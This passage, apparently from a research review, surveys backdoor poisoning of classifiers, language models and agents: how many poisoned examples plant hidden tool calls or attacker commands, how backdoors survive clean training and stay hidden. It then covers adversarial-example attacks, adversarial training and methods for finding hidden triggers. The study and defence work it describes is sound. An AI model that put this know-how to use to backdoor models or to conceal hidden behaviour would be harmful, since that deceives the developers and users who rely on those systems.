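In *Poisoning Fine-tuning Datasets of Constitutional Classifiers*, Bowers, Ali and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in a smaller kind of system, a fine-tuned safety classifier. About 32 poisoned examples were enough to backdoor it at every training-set size they tested.

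Other behaviours take many more examples. *SilentCall* (2026) describes 161 fine-tuning runs on a model with 4 billion weights. The backdoor made the model issue a hidden tool call (a request to run an outside program or service), and the researchers counted a run as successful if the backdoor worked at least 90% of the time. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, even when those examples made up 49% of the data, and success became common only at about 1,000. The clean data varied only fourfold, from 795 to 3,181 examples, so this is a narrower test of dilution than the one on Llama. It still shows that raising the poisoned share of the data can't make up for having too few poisoned examples.

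The fraction of poisoned examples still affected how well the backdoor stayed hidden. Of the 36 successfully backdoored models trained on at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 made the hidden call on no more than 2% of prompts without the trigger. Models trained on more poisoned examples than clean ones could learn to make the call even without the trigger. An attacker who wants to stay hidden therefore needs enough poisoned examples to install the backdoor, but no more than the number of clean ones.

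### Backdoors fade under some kinds of clean training

A developer who keeps training a poisoned model on clean data may weaken the backdoor without knowing it is there. Souly and colleagues tested this by continuing Pythia's pretraining on clean text for at least 1,700 steps. The success rate of the German-switching backdoor fell slowly. In one run with five poisoned batches, it fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps, so each further drop took much more training than the last. How quickly the backdoor faded also depended on how the poison had been spread over the batches, but three cases were too few to establish a pattern.

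Clean training can also help the attacker by making a developer less likely to discover the backdoor by accident. Just after poisoning, Pythia sometimes switched to German in response to a phrase that merely resembled the trigger. Further clean training quickly corrected most of these mistakes, while the real trigger kept working for longer.

Clean fine-tuning had a stronger effect. When all the poisoned examples came at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, about 100,000 clean examples afterwards reduced the attack success rate to almost zero, however many poisoned examples the model had seen. Training against the unwanted behaviour took fewer examples. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned the backdoored models on German questions with English answers, as a stand-in for safety training. The success rate fell below 30% for GPT-3.5 Turbo after 100 such examples, and to almost zero for Pythia after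 2,000.

This last test may be too favourable to the defender, because it assumes the defender knows which behaviour to train against. Unlike the toy filter, real networks share weights between behaviours, so clean training can disturb a backdoor indirectly. This effect is presumably strongest when the clean examples involve the behaviour that the backdoor controls.

### A backdoor that lasted until deployment

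Souly and colleagues did not test whether their gibberish backdoor would survive the full training of a usable assistant. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied this question in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, using a more dangerous behaviour. They wanted an agent, a model that carries out tasks by running commands on a computer, to run the attacker's chosen command when it encountered a trigger. They poisoned 0.1% of a 100-billion-token pretraining corpus and trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on it. They then turned each model into an agent through three further stages of training on clean data only.

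The backdoor survived all three stages. After the last one, its success rate was 92.7% for the largest model, 51.9% for the middle one and 13.1% for the smallest. On ordinary tasks without the trigger, the poisoned models performed about as well as clean ones and almost never ran the attacker's command.

These success rates count a prompt as a success if the agent ran the command in any of 32 attempts. Hu and colleagues chose this measure because a deployed agent may meet the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. But even a weak backdoor, with an independent 8% chance of success on each attempt, would score about 93%. The backdoor in the largest model worked on 50.9% of single attempts, with a range of 37.2% to 61.8% over three training runs. If each attempt had that chance independently on every prompt, at least one success in 32 would be practically certain. The 92.7%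 success rate over 32 attempts therefore means that the backdoor worked often on most prompts but hardly ever on about 7% of them.

These results are for a trigger that could occur naturally in a user's request. With a rare string as the trigger, the largest model succeeded on only 10.5% of prompts when given 32 attempts at each, and on 1.8% of single attempts.

The poison fraction of 0.1% amounts to about 500,000 documents, 2,000 times as many as the 250 that produced gibberish. Hu and colleagues also tried lower fractions, using the rare string and one training run for each fraction. Success in 32 attempts fell from 20.0% at 0.1% to 0.8% at 0.01%, and was 1.4% at 0.0005%, a small rise they attribute to noise. The lowest fraction still amounts to 2,500 documents, so 250 would probably not have been enough for this attack. The experiment can't show whether the count or the fraction matters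 more, because every model trained on the same amount of text.

Clean training after pretraining does not always remove a backdoor. In the largest model, the backdoor's success rate rose from 30.2% after pretraining to 92.0% after the first stage of clean training, probably because the model first had to learn the format in which agents receive requests and issue commands. This clean training did not directly counter the planted behaviour, whereas the German questions with English answers did.

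### Stronger triggers for smaller fractions

An attacker can also make up for fewer poisoned examples with a stronger trigger. Peinemann and colleagues took this to the extreme when they backdoored a linear classifier with a single strong example. The toy filter shows how the trade-off depends on the clean data. If m poisoned messages each repeat the rare word r times, spam that repeats it as often gets through when m·r² exceeds λ. Now suppose that clean mail contains small random amounts of the trigger, +s or −s with equal probability. This adds n·s²·v² to the loss, and the condition becomes

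m·r² > λ + n·s².

When s = 0, the number of clean messages, n, makes no difference. Otherwise, once n is large, the attacker needs r to exceed about s·√(n/m), so the required trigger strength is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the poison fraction.

*Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) proved this law for a more general linear classifier and found a different one for a model that can learn new features. The clean data form two overlapping clouds of points, one for each class. The attacker takes a fraction π of one class, moves those examples a distance α in the trigger's direction, and gives them the other class's label. In the linear model, training changes the weight in that direction in proportion to π·α. At test time, the trigger moves an input by α in the same direction, so the score changes in proportion to π·α². To keep the score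 change constant as π shrinks, the attacker has to increase α in proportion to π^(−1/2).

Their second model adds one squared term:

f(x) = w·x + (β/2)(u·x)² + c.

The model can learn the direction u as a feature, and β sets its weight. With clean data alone, the best β is zero, so the squared term does nothing. When u lines up with the trigger, the poisoned examples make β negative, with a size proportional to π·α², and the term acts as a trigger detector. It hardly affects ordinary inputs, for which u·x is small, but for triggered inputs (u·x)² is about α², so the score changes by an amount proportional to π·α⁴. The required trigger strength now grows only as π^(−1/4). Because squaring removes the sign, the detector should also respond to the exact negative of the trigger, which the attacker never used.

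The following strengths come from their limiting formulas, for a 90% attack success rate against a classifier with about 93% clean accuracy. They are measured in units of the data's natural spread in the trigger's direction.

| Fraction of the class poisoned | Strength needed, linear model | Strength needed, model that learns the feature |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 25 | 6 |
| 0.01% | 251 | 19 |
| 0.0001% | 2,507 | 60 |

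A fraction 10,000 times smaller thus requires a trigger 100 times stronger in the linear model, but only 10 times stronger in the other model. The attacker's maximum success rate is the same in both models, about 98.5% in this example, because some triggered inputs resemble their true class too strongly for any trigger to overcome.

Seddik and Seddik checked the two laws on simulated data with the same averages and covariances as three sets of small images. The measured exponents were close to −1/2 and −1/4, but they come from data in which between 1% and 36% of the examples were poisoned, far above the fractions in pretraining. They also trained neural networks on such data with and without feature learning. At every fraction tested, a weaker trigger could backdoor the networks that learned features.

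Seddik and Seddik overstate their result when they present it as a theoretical counterpart to the near-constant count in language models. For a trigger of fixed strength, both of their laws require a fixed fraction of poisoned data. The poison fraction fell 22-fold between the smallest and largest models of Souly and colleagues. The laws imply that the attacker would have needed a trigger about 2.2 times as strong with feature learning, or 4.7 times as strong without it, but the same trigger worked throughout. The theory assumes that clean data vary in every direction, including the trigger's, so every additional clean example adds resistance. But a string that never occurs in clean text is closer to the toy filter with s = 0.

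### When a stronger trigger helps the defender

Seddik and Seddik assume that the trigger is equally strong in training and in use. But an attacker may have to use a weaker trigger after training, for example if a sticker on a road sign has to stay small. In *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026) kept the trigger's strength in use fixed and varied only its strength in the training data. As the training trigger became stronger, the attack success rate first rose and then fell, while accuracy on clean inputs increased.

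The toy filter behaves in the same way. With m poisoned messages that each repeat the rare word r times, the word's weight is

v = −2mr / (λ + mr²).

As the trigger strength r increases, this weight first becomes more negative, then shrinks towards zero as the r² term in the denominator dominates. It shrinks because training only pushes the poisoned messages to a score of about −1, and if they repeat the word many times, a small weight per repetition is enough. The table shows the result for five poisoned messages and λ = 10.

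| Repetitions in the poisoned messages | Weight of the word | Score of later spam that contains it twice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.67 | −0.33 (gets through) |
| 4 | −0.44 | +0.11 (caught) |
| 10 | −0.20 | +0.61 (caught) |

The weight is most negative at r = √(λ/m), about 1.4 here. Flynn and colleagues derived an equation of the same form for linear classifiers on high-dimensional data, and proved that a peak also exists for the logistic loss. In their equation, the best training strength scales with the inverse square root of the poison fraction, so an attacker with fewer poisoned examples should make the trigger stronger.

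Clean accuracy improves because examples with a strong trigger are easy to fit. A mislabelled picture with a faint trigger looks much like an ordinary picture with the wrong label, and it pulls the classifier away from the correct rule. With a strong trigger, the classifier can fit the false label using the trigger alone. Flynn and colleagues showed that the gain depends on the number of training examples being limited relative to the number of features, and that it vanishes in their model when examples far outnumber features.

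In tests on two classes of CIFAR-10 photographs with a poison fraction of 5%, logistic regression results closely matched the theory's predictions. The theory doesn't cover deep networks, but in the same tests a ResNet-18 with a 2-by-2-pixel corner mark showed the same rise and fall in attack success, averaged over 25 runs.

This finding helps defenders only a little. An attacker who knows about the peak can use a moderately strong trigger in training, and one who can strengthen the trigger later, as Chen and colleagues did with their glasses, avoids the problem. It matters more for researchers who test defences, because a very conspicuous training trigger may produce a weaker attack than a moderate one.

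Flynn and colleagues also found that triggers work best in directions in which clean data vary least, because few clean examples then counteract the change. Seddik and Seddik write that high-variance directions are easier for the attacker, but their formula implies the opposite. The required strength is inversely proportional to √(vᵀΣ⁻¹v), where v is the trigger's direction and Σ is the covariance matrix. This square root is largest where the data vary least, and the quantity under it is what Yang and colleagues maximised to arrive at their checkerboard.

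### Five images near a class boundary

There are also few clean examples near the decision boundary to counteract the poisoned ones. Feng, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *The Eminence in Shadow*, designed an attack that exploits this. They used a surrogate network to find a faint pattern that gives images from all classes similar internal features, in a sparse region between the classes. A few poisoned examples then train the victim's network to assign that region to the attacker's chosen class.

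According to their analysis, a relabelled example near the boundary changes the network's weights about ten times as much as one deep inside a class. They also derived a bound in which the share of the region the attacker fails to capture shrinks exponentially with the number of poisoned examples. In their controlled tests, five to ten examples captured the whole region more than 95% of the time.

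With 0.01% of the training data poisoned, which is five images in CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded on 99.4% of triggered images for a ResNet-18 when the attacker knew the network's design and had similar data. The success rate was 99.9% when the attacker had neither advantage. Across three image datasets and six types of network, most success rates were above 90%, and the lowest was 87.4%. Feng and colleagues report that clean accuracy fell by less than half a percentage point, but in their detailed results convolutional networks lost between 2.2 and 7.6 points on TinyImageNet, the hardest of the three datasets.

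As with the optimised triggers for tabular data, some of this success may come from the pattern itself rather than the poisoning. Testing the same pattern on an unpoisoned network would show how much the five images contribute.

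## Finding the blind spots of a trained image classifier

An optimised pattern can also fool a network that nobody has poisoned. Christian Szegedy and colleagues demonstrated this in 2013, in the work that gave adversarial examples their name. They took image classifiers that did well on held-out pictures and searched for the smallest change that would produce a chosen wrong answer. For a picture x and a wrong class t, they looked for a change r that minimises

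c · ‖r‖ + ℓ(x + r, t)

while keeping every pixel value in its valid range. The first term keeps the change small. The second is the usual training loss, computed as if t were the correct label, so it falls as the network moves towards the wrong answer. The constant c sets the balance. The search resembles training, except that the weights stay fixed and the picture changes.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) summarises the results. The search succeeded reliably, and on ImageNet people could not tell the altered pictures from the originals. Simple linear classifiers had the same weakness. The same altered picture often fooled networks with a different architecture, or networks trained on a different part of the data, so these errors are not just accidents of one training run. Szegedy and colleagues called them blind spots.

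### Why random testing misses them

A linear classifier shows how accurate models can have such errors without anyone noticing. A CIFAR-10 picture has 32 by 32 pixels in three colours, which makes 3,072 values between 0 and 1. Suppose that every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01, and that the attacker may change each value by at most 8/255, or 8 brightness levels. An attacker who knows the weights raises the values with positive weights and lowers the others. All 3,072 changes then push the score in the same direction, and it moves by

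3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.96.

A tester who raises or lowers each value by the same amount at random gets contributions that mostly cancel. The score typically moves by

√3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.017.

If a picture scores 0.1 and the decision boundary is at 0, a random change of 8 levels per value pushes it across the boundary about once in 200 million tries. The attacker can push it across with a change of one level per value, which moves the score by 0.12.

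Goodfellow and colleagues show that if the n weights have average size m and each change is limited to ε, the attacker can move the score by εmn. A random change typically moves it by about εm√n, so the attacker's advantage is a factor of roughly √n, which grows with the size of the picture.

| Values per picture | Score change, aligned with the weights | Typical score change, random | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
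| 784 (MNIST) | 0.25 | 0.009 | 28 |
| 3,072 (CIFAR-10) | 0.96 | 0.017 | 55 |
| 150,528 (a common ImageNet size) | 47 | 0.12 | 388 |

Larger pictures may come with smaller weights, which would reduce both kinds of change but leave the ratio as it is.

Training on random noise fails to protect a classifier against adversarial pictures for the same reason. Goodfellow and colleagues trained digit classifiers on pictures with random changes as large as the attacker's. These networks still misclassified 86% to 90% of adversarial pictures, compared with 89.4% for a network trained without noise.

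Random inputs reveal a different kind of error. When Goodfellow and colleagues gave a digit classifier 10,000 images of pure noise, it assigned some digit a probability above one half for 98% of them. Such images are of little use to an attacker who needs the input to look ordinary to a person.

### Following the gradient

A neural network has no single list of weights whose signs an attacker can read off. The gradient of the loss with respect to the picture serves the same purpose, because it gives the effect of a small change in each pixel value. The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues moves every value by the full permitted amount in the direction that raises the loss:

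x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ ℓ(θ, x, y)).

Here y is the correct label. The attack needs only one gradient computation per picture.

On MNIST, the fast gradient sign method with ε = 0.25 caused a linear classifier to misclassify 99.9% of test digits. A neural network misclassified 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. A change of this size, a quarter of the brightness range, is easy to see, but people can still read the digits. On CIFAR-10, with ε = 0.1, the error rate was 87%.

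*Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) reports an error rate of around 63–69% on ImageNet for limits from 2 to 32 brightness levels. Raising the limit 16-fold made little difference, probably because the gradient at the original picture is a poor guide to what happens far from it.

The iterated form, called projected gradient descent, takes several smaller steps and recomputes the gradient each time:

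δ_new = clip(δ + α · sign(∇ₓ ℓ(θ, x + δ, y))).

The total change so far is δ, the step size is α, and "clip" cuts any change larger than ε back to ε. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) used ten steps during training, with α = 2/255 and ε = 8/255. Four steps in the same direction would reach the limit, so the other six let the attack correct its direction.

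Because a weak attack makes any defence look good, researchers commonly use AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks that needs no manual tuning. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists them as two versions of projected gradient descent, an attack that looks for a nearby decision boundary, and the Square Attack, which uses no gradients. A network's robust accuracy is the share of test pictures that it still classifies correctly after all the attacks. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, point out that this is an upper limit on the true figure, because a stronger attack might succeed where these fail.

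### Attacks without the weights

An attacker with black-box access cannot compute the gradient directly, but can attack a surrogate model instead. *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification* (Miller, Xiang and Kesidis, 2019) describes how the attacker builds the surrogate's training set by submitting inputs to the target and recording its outputs. The attack works on the target to the extent that adversarial examples transfer from the surrogate. Once the surrogate is trained, the attacker can use it to attack any number of images without further queries, but some of the adversarial examples will fail to transfer.

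If the service returns scores or probabilities, the attacker can estimate the gradient for a given picture. The simplest method changes one pixel value at a time and records the change in score. This takes 3,073 queries per step for a CIFAR-10 picture and 150,529 for a picture of the ImageNet size above.

Using random patterns takes far fewer queries. The attacker adds a faint random pattern to the picture, subtracts the same pattern from the original, and compares the two scores. In the linear example, testing 50 patterns takes 100 queries, and averaging the patterns, weighted by their effects, gives the right sign for about 55% of the weights. That is only slightly better than guessing, but changing all 3,072 values according to these signs moves the score by about 0.1, nearly six times the typical effect of a random change. The Square Attack skips the estimate and tries random square-shaped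 changes, keeping those that help. On ImageNet pictures, score-based attacks typically take between a few hundred and some tens of thousands of queries per picture. Forcing a particular wrong answer takes more queries than causing any error.

An attacker who sees only the label can trace the decision boundary:

1. Start from a picture that the classifier already assigns to another class, and blend it with the original. Repeatedly halving the interval between a blend that gets the wrong label and one that gets the right label locates the boundary to within a thousandth of the distance in ten queries.
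2. Submit many slightly altered copies of the picture at the boundary. The labels show which alterations lead to which side, and averaging them gives an estimate of the boundary's direction.
3. Use this direction to move to a picture that still gets the wrong label but lies further from the boundary, then blend towards the original again.

With 100 altered copies per round, 30 rounds take about 3,300 queries. Label-only attacks on ImageNet pictures typically need thousands to hundreds of thousands of queries, depending on how small the final change has to be.

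Attackers of commercial products can usually query the classifier but not see its weights. Hiding the weights makes an attack harder but doesn't prevent it. Rounding the scores or returning only labels makes it harder still. Thousands of near-identical queries are also easy to notice, and Miller and colleagues argue that a service can detect the querying used to build a surrogate model.

### Training on adversarial examples

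The most widely studied defence, adversarial training, attacks the network while it learns. It replaces the loss on each training picture with the largest loss that the attacker could cause within the limit:

L_adv(θ) = (1/n) · Σᵢ max ℓ(θ, xᵢ + δ, yᵢ), with no entry of δ larger than ε.

In practice, the trainer approximates the maximum by running an attack on each batch, then adjusts the weights as usual. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that a training step with a ten-step attack takes nine times as much compute as an ordinary step.

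Goodfellow and colleagues used a version that needs less computation, averaging the loss on each clean picture with the loss on the same picture after a single gradient step. On MNIST, it lowered the network's error rate on adversarial digits from 89.4% to 17.9% and slightly improved its accuracy on clean digits. The new network still misclassified 19.6% of the adversarial digits made for the original network. An attacker who knows the new network's weights could use those digits too, so the network was more vulnerable than the 17.9% error rate indicated.

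Adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy on photographs. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) measured this drop for all 186 adversarially trained models in RobustBench, a public catalogue of models tested with AutoAttack. For each of three standard tests, the next table compares the model with the highest robust accuracy to the most accurate ordinary classifier.

| Test and limit per value | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Correct answers that the attacks overturn | Clean accuracy of the best ordinary classifier |
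|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% | 20% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% | 40% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% | 21% | 91.0% |

Bunzel published these figures in July 2026, and the newest model in the catalogue dated from 2024. The catalogue's records therefore did not change in 2025 or the first half of 2026, though researchers may have reported better results elsewhere.

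The best ordinary classifiers often have newer designs, which explains part of their lead in clean accuracy over robust ones. When Bunzel compared only models of the same design, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by an average of 7.9 points on CIFAR-10, 14.0 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet. That is a large loss for a system that nobody attacks, but going without adversarial training is much worse if attacks do happen. Salvatore and colleagues tested an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with 94.78% clean accuracy and found that its robust accuracy was 0%.

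A perfect score on these tests may be impossible because some of the changed pictures no longer look like their original class. In a small study, Bartoldson and colleagues showed people the CIFAR-10 pictures that AutoAttack had produced against the team's best network, and people agreed with the original label only about 90% of the time. The best robust accuracy is about 25 points below a perfect score but only about 15 points below this human level.

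High robust accuracy also shows only that a classifier resists small changes of the kind tested. *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models* (2023) studied the opposite error, in which a classifier keeps its answer when it should change it. The researchers gradually altered a picture until it looked like something else, while the network's output stayed almost constant. Adversarially trained networks remained confident under changes far larger than those used in their training. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports that adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers can resist small changes without sorting pictures the way people do.

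### Are networks too linear?

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks are vulnerable for the same reason as the linear classifier above. Designers build them from nearly linear parts because these are easy to train, and this lets many tiny input changes add up. This near-linearity explains why a single gradient step works so well. It could also explain transfer, since networks that behave roughly like linear classifiers will learn similar weights from similar data. When a neural network and a linear classifier both misclassified an adversarial digit, they gave the same wrong answer 84.6% of the time.

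A radial basis function network, a much less linear model, is confident only near patterns it has stored. When tested, it misclassified 55.4% of adversarial digits, but its average confidence in those errors was 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on clean digits. Such models generalise poorly, and deeper versions did not fit even the training data well.

*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the linear explanation of adversarial examples. Many networks are piecewise linear, meaning that their output follows a straight line until a kink, where the slope changes. The researchers located every kink along the path from a picture to its adversarial version. The two pictures lay on different linear pieces, and the adversarial direction had more kinks than a random one. The paper concludes that this falsifies the linear explanation, but the result rules out only the strict version,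 in which both pictures lie on one piece. A score can still fall steadily across many kinks if the slope changes little at each, which is enough for small changes to add up.

### Patterns that people do not use

Another explanation is that the classifier has learned something true about the data that people cannot see. Suppose that in pictures of one class, each of the 3,072 values is on average 2 levels above or below the midpoint, following a fixed pattern, and that the other class has the reverse pattern. Each value also varies independently by about 40 levels from picture to picture. A classifier that uses a single value is then right only 52% of the time, but one that uses all of them is right 99.7% of the time. If an attacker shifts every value 4 levels toward the other class's pattern, the classifier that uses all the values is wrong 99.7% of the time.

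*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) calls such a pattern a useful but non-robust feature. A feature f is useful if the average of y · f(x) is positive, where x is a picture and y is its label, +1 or −1. It is robust if the average is still positive after an attacker makes the worst permitted change to each picture.

To test whether real photographs contain such features, they altered each CIFAR-10 training picture slightly until an ordinary network assigned it to another class, then labelled it as that class. To a person, the new labels look wrong, such as "cat" for a picture of a dog. They trained a new network on these pictures alone and tested it on ordinary pictures with correct labels. When they chose the false classes at random, the new network classified 63.3% of the test pictures correctly, compared with 10% for guessing.

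In a stricter version, Ilyas and colleagues assigned the false classes by a fixed rule, so every picture of one class got the same wrong label. A network that relied on the visible content would then get almost every test picture wrong. The new network still got 43.7% right, which is strong evidence that the slight changes carried real information about the classes. They also found that network designs that learned more from these pictures were more vulnerable to adversarial examples transferred from the original network. This fits the idea that adversarial examples transfer when networks share non-robust features.

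These features do not account for every adversarial example. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) distinguish examples that use them from those that exploit "bugs", errors peculiar to one set of weights. To tell the two apart, they trained four more networks in the same way from different random starting points. An adversarial picture that also changes these networks' answers probably uses a feature of the data, while one that fools only the original probably exploits a bug.

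The bugs were fragile. When Crawford and colleagues flipped, cropped, rotated or recoloured pictures that they had designed not to transfer, the network returned to the correct answer for 86% of them, but it kept its wrong answer for 95% of ordinary adversarial pictures. Bugs made up a sizeable share of successful attacks only when the permitted changes were very small. Because bugs seldom transfer, an attacker who relies on a surrogate would mostly have to use features.

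Researchers still disagree about what these non-robust features are. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) argues that truly useful features should also help networks trained by other methods, and questions whether non-robust features do. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) suggests that people can recognise some of them. When the researchers averaged the changes that many networks produced for the same picture, the noise cancelled out and shapes such as a frog appeared.

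### Too much space and too little data

Even a classifier that is rarely wrong can have an error close to almost every input, because of the geometry of the input space alone. *Backdoors in ML Models* (Choi and Wu, 2026), a set of notes from an MIT lecture, explains this for inputs of n random bits. If a classifier is wrong on 1% of all inputs, almost every input is within a small multiple of √n bit flips of an error. For n = 3,072, the formula in the notes puts 99% of inputs within 168 flips of an error, which is about 5% of the bits. The argument assumes that the bits are independent, but neighbouring pixels are not, so it makes adversarial examples plausible without proving that photographs must have them.

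Salvatore and colleagues measured how much of the space of pictures a network assigns to each class. They started from random noise and followed the gradient until the network was at least 90% confident of the class. They repeated this many times and counted the directions in which the resulting pictures varied. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the pictures varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible dimensions, whereas real photographs of a class varied in about 10 to 20. If the region for "cat" extends in nearly every direction, any picture of a dog is likely to be close to it. Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional classes had higher robust accuracy.

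This correlation is weaker evidence than it seems. Each search starts from different noise and stops as soon as the network is confident. If small changes are enough to make it confident, the final pictures will vary about as much as the noise did. The high dimension may therefore partly reflect the network's vulnerability rather than cause it.

More data helps when the training is adversarial. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted formulas to many training runs to predict how robustness depends on the network's size and the amount and quality of the data. Guided by these formulas, they trained a network on 300 million synthetic pictures, compared with CIFAR-10's 50,000 real ones, and raised the record for robust accuracy from 71% to 74%. The formulas also predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, about the human level. Getting there would take roughly 10³⁰ arithmetic operations even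 with unlimited data, whereas their record-setting network took just over 10²¹.

There is less reason to think that more data alone would help ordinary training. In the example with the hidden pattern, more pictures only let the classifier learn the pattern more precisely. Salvatore and colleagues found the same high-dimensional classes in CLIP, a model trained on a very large set of images and text. *The Impact of Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* reports that increasing the data tenfold reduced attack success by about 3.2% on average, while increasing the model size tenfold reduced it by about 13.4%. Those attacks used noise, masks and similar distortions instead of gradients, so the figures may not apply to the attacks described here.

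The explanations are partly compatible. Many attacks exploit non-robust features, and near-linearity explains how tiny changes to thousands of pixels can add up to a large effect. Lack of data seems to explain the limits of adversarial training better than it explains the vulnerability of ordinary networks.

### Equal weighting and clean data

Weighting all sources equally is a poor explanation for blind spots in networks trained on only clean data. A developer could reduce the toy spam filter's backdoor by giving less weight to messages from strangers, because the filter learned the false rule only from those messages. In the hidden-pattern example, the network learns the same fragile rule from every picture, whoever supplied it, so giving some sources a tenth of the weight of others would not change which pattern predicts the class.

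Ordinary training treats robust and non-robust features alike, as Ilyas and colleagues emphasise, because a feature lowers the loss only by helping to predict the label. Reweighting whole pictures in the loss does not change this equal treatment of the features within them.

They also ran an experiment that kept ordinary, equally weighted training and changed only the pictures. They used an adversarially trained network to rebuild the training set so that it contained mainly the features that network relied on. A new network trained on the rebuilt set was substantially more robust than usual. But when Crawford and colleagues repeated this with a limit of 8/255, robust accuracy was only 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training. They found that the rebuilt pictures still contained non-robust features. The experiment shows that the content of the training data affects robustness, but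 rebuilding the training set is not a practical substitute for adversarial training.

Some researchers have given more weight to pictures near the decision boundary during adversarial training. *Initial Query*, a page on the security researcher Nicholas Carlini's website, reproduces RobustBench results that include this method. It achieved 59.64% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, while a method not described as reweighted achieved 59.53% with the same architecture. This comparison gives no sign of a large benefit from reweighting, though it is not a controlled experiment, and the reweighted method used a slightly smaller limit on the changes to the pictures.

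Adversarial training is the clearest evidence that equal weighting does not cause these blind spots. It still weights every example's loss by 1/n and changes only the picture used to compute that loss, yet it raises robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from about zero to 75%. A poisoned network can have these ordinary blind spots as well as its backdoor, so finding a small change that fools a network does not prove that anyone tampered with its training.

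## Searching a poisoned classifier for its hidden trigger

A picture with a trigger on it is also an adversarial example for the poisoned network, so anyone who has the weights can look for a backdoor with much the same gradient search that finds ordinary blind spots. The toy spam filter has only two weights, so finding its trigger doesn't require a search. A rival spammer or the filter's owner can read the weights, see that v is strongly negative, and learn which word triggers the backdoor.

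### Strangers can build their own triggers

Sun, Agarwal and Kolter (2020) tested whether this also holds for image networks in *Poisoned classifiers are not only backdoored, they are fundamentally broken*. In their setup, a stranger has the weights and some test images, but not the trigger or the training data.

An ordinary gradient search produces changes that look like noise, with at most vague traces of the trigger. Sun and colleagues therefore made the classifier f more robust first, without retraining it. Their version adds random noise to the picture, removes it again with a separate denoising network D, and classifies the result. Its answer is the most probable class over many draws of the noise:

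g(x) = the class c that maximises P( f(D(x + noise)) = c ).

Fooling g takes larger changes, and these tend to have visible shapes. When the classifier was poisoned, the changes contained patches of dense colour, mostly in the trigger's colours. A person then picked a suspicious region and made a 30-by-30-pixel patch from it, either by cropping the region or by filling a square with one of its colours.

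The researchers tried this on two-class and five-class ImageNet classifiers poisoned with the BadNets attack, the clean-label attack of Turner, Tsipras and Mądry, and the hidden-trigger attack of Saha and colleagues.

| Attack | Classes | Success of the original trigger | Success of the stranger's trigger | Success of randomly cropped patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 2 | 91.6% | 98.8% | 20.4% |
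| BadNets | 5 | 72.6% | 89.2% | 11.0% |
| Clean-label | 2 | 90.0% | 93.8% | 8.2% |
| Clean-label | 5 | 59.0% | 67.9% | 18.0% |
| Hidden trigger | 2 | 94.0% | 99.8% | 14.9% |
| Hidden trigger | 5 | 74.6% | 82.3% | 14.3% |

The stranger's trigger worked better than the attacker's own in every case, and often looked quite different from it. The margins are less certain than the table suggests, because the tests used only 50 pictures for the two-class models and 200 for the others, and at least one of the figures is for the best of several patches.

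A well-designed patch can fool a clean classifier too, so Sun and colleagues applied the procedure to clean classifiers as a control. They saw no obvious colour patches at the usual strength, and the patches they made from stronger changes caused few errors. The successful patches therefore depended on the poisoning. A black-and-white trigger in a classifier of pandas and airplanes was harder to spot because pandas have the same colours, but a cropped patch still succeeded 88.6% of the time, compared with 75.8% for the original trigger.

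People with little experience could also do this. Fifteen volunteers with basic knowledge of machine learning each judged whether 50 classifiers were clean or poisoned. Those who used the full method were right 89% of the time. Those who worked without the noise and denoising were right 68% of the time, and those who used heat maps of the pixels that influenced each answer were right 52% of the time, which is close to chance. The patches made with the full method worked 97% of the time on poisoned classifiers and 6% of the time on clean ones.

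An attacker who publishes a model with this kind of backdoor also makes the backdoor available to competitors. Sun and colleagues' broader conclusion, that poisoned classifiers have no secret backdoors, goes beyond their evidence, because they tested only patches and left out models whose trigger was a colour filter over the whole picture. Cryptographic backdoors are also a counterexample, since they can stay private.

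### The smallest patch that works

A defender with many classes to check would prefer a measurement to visual inspection. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) measures how large a patch must be to make the classifier assign every picture to a given class. The patch should be smaller for a class with a backdoor than for other classes.

The method describes a candidate trigger by a pattern Δ and a mask m, which gives each pixel a value between 0 and 1:

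x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ.

This is the formula that Chen and colleagues used to blend glasses into faces, with a separate opacity for each pixel. For each class t, the defender uses gradient descent to find the m and Δ that minimise

average of ℓ(x′, t) over clean pictures + λ · (sum of the mask values).

The first term pushes all pictures into class t, and the second keeps the patch small. The method adjusts λ during optimization so that at least 99% of the pictures still end up in t.

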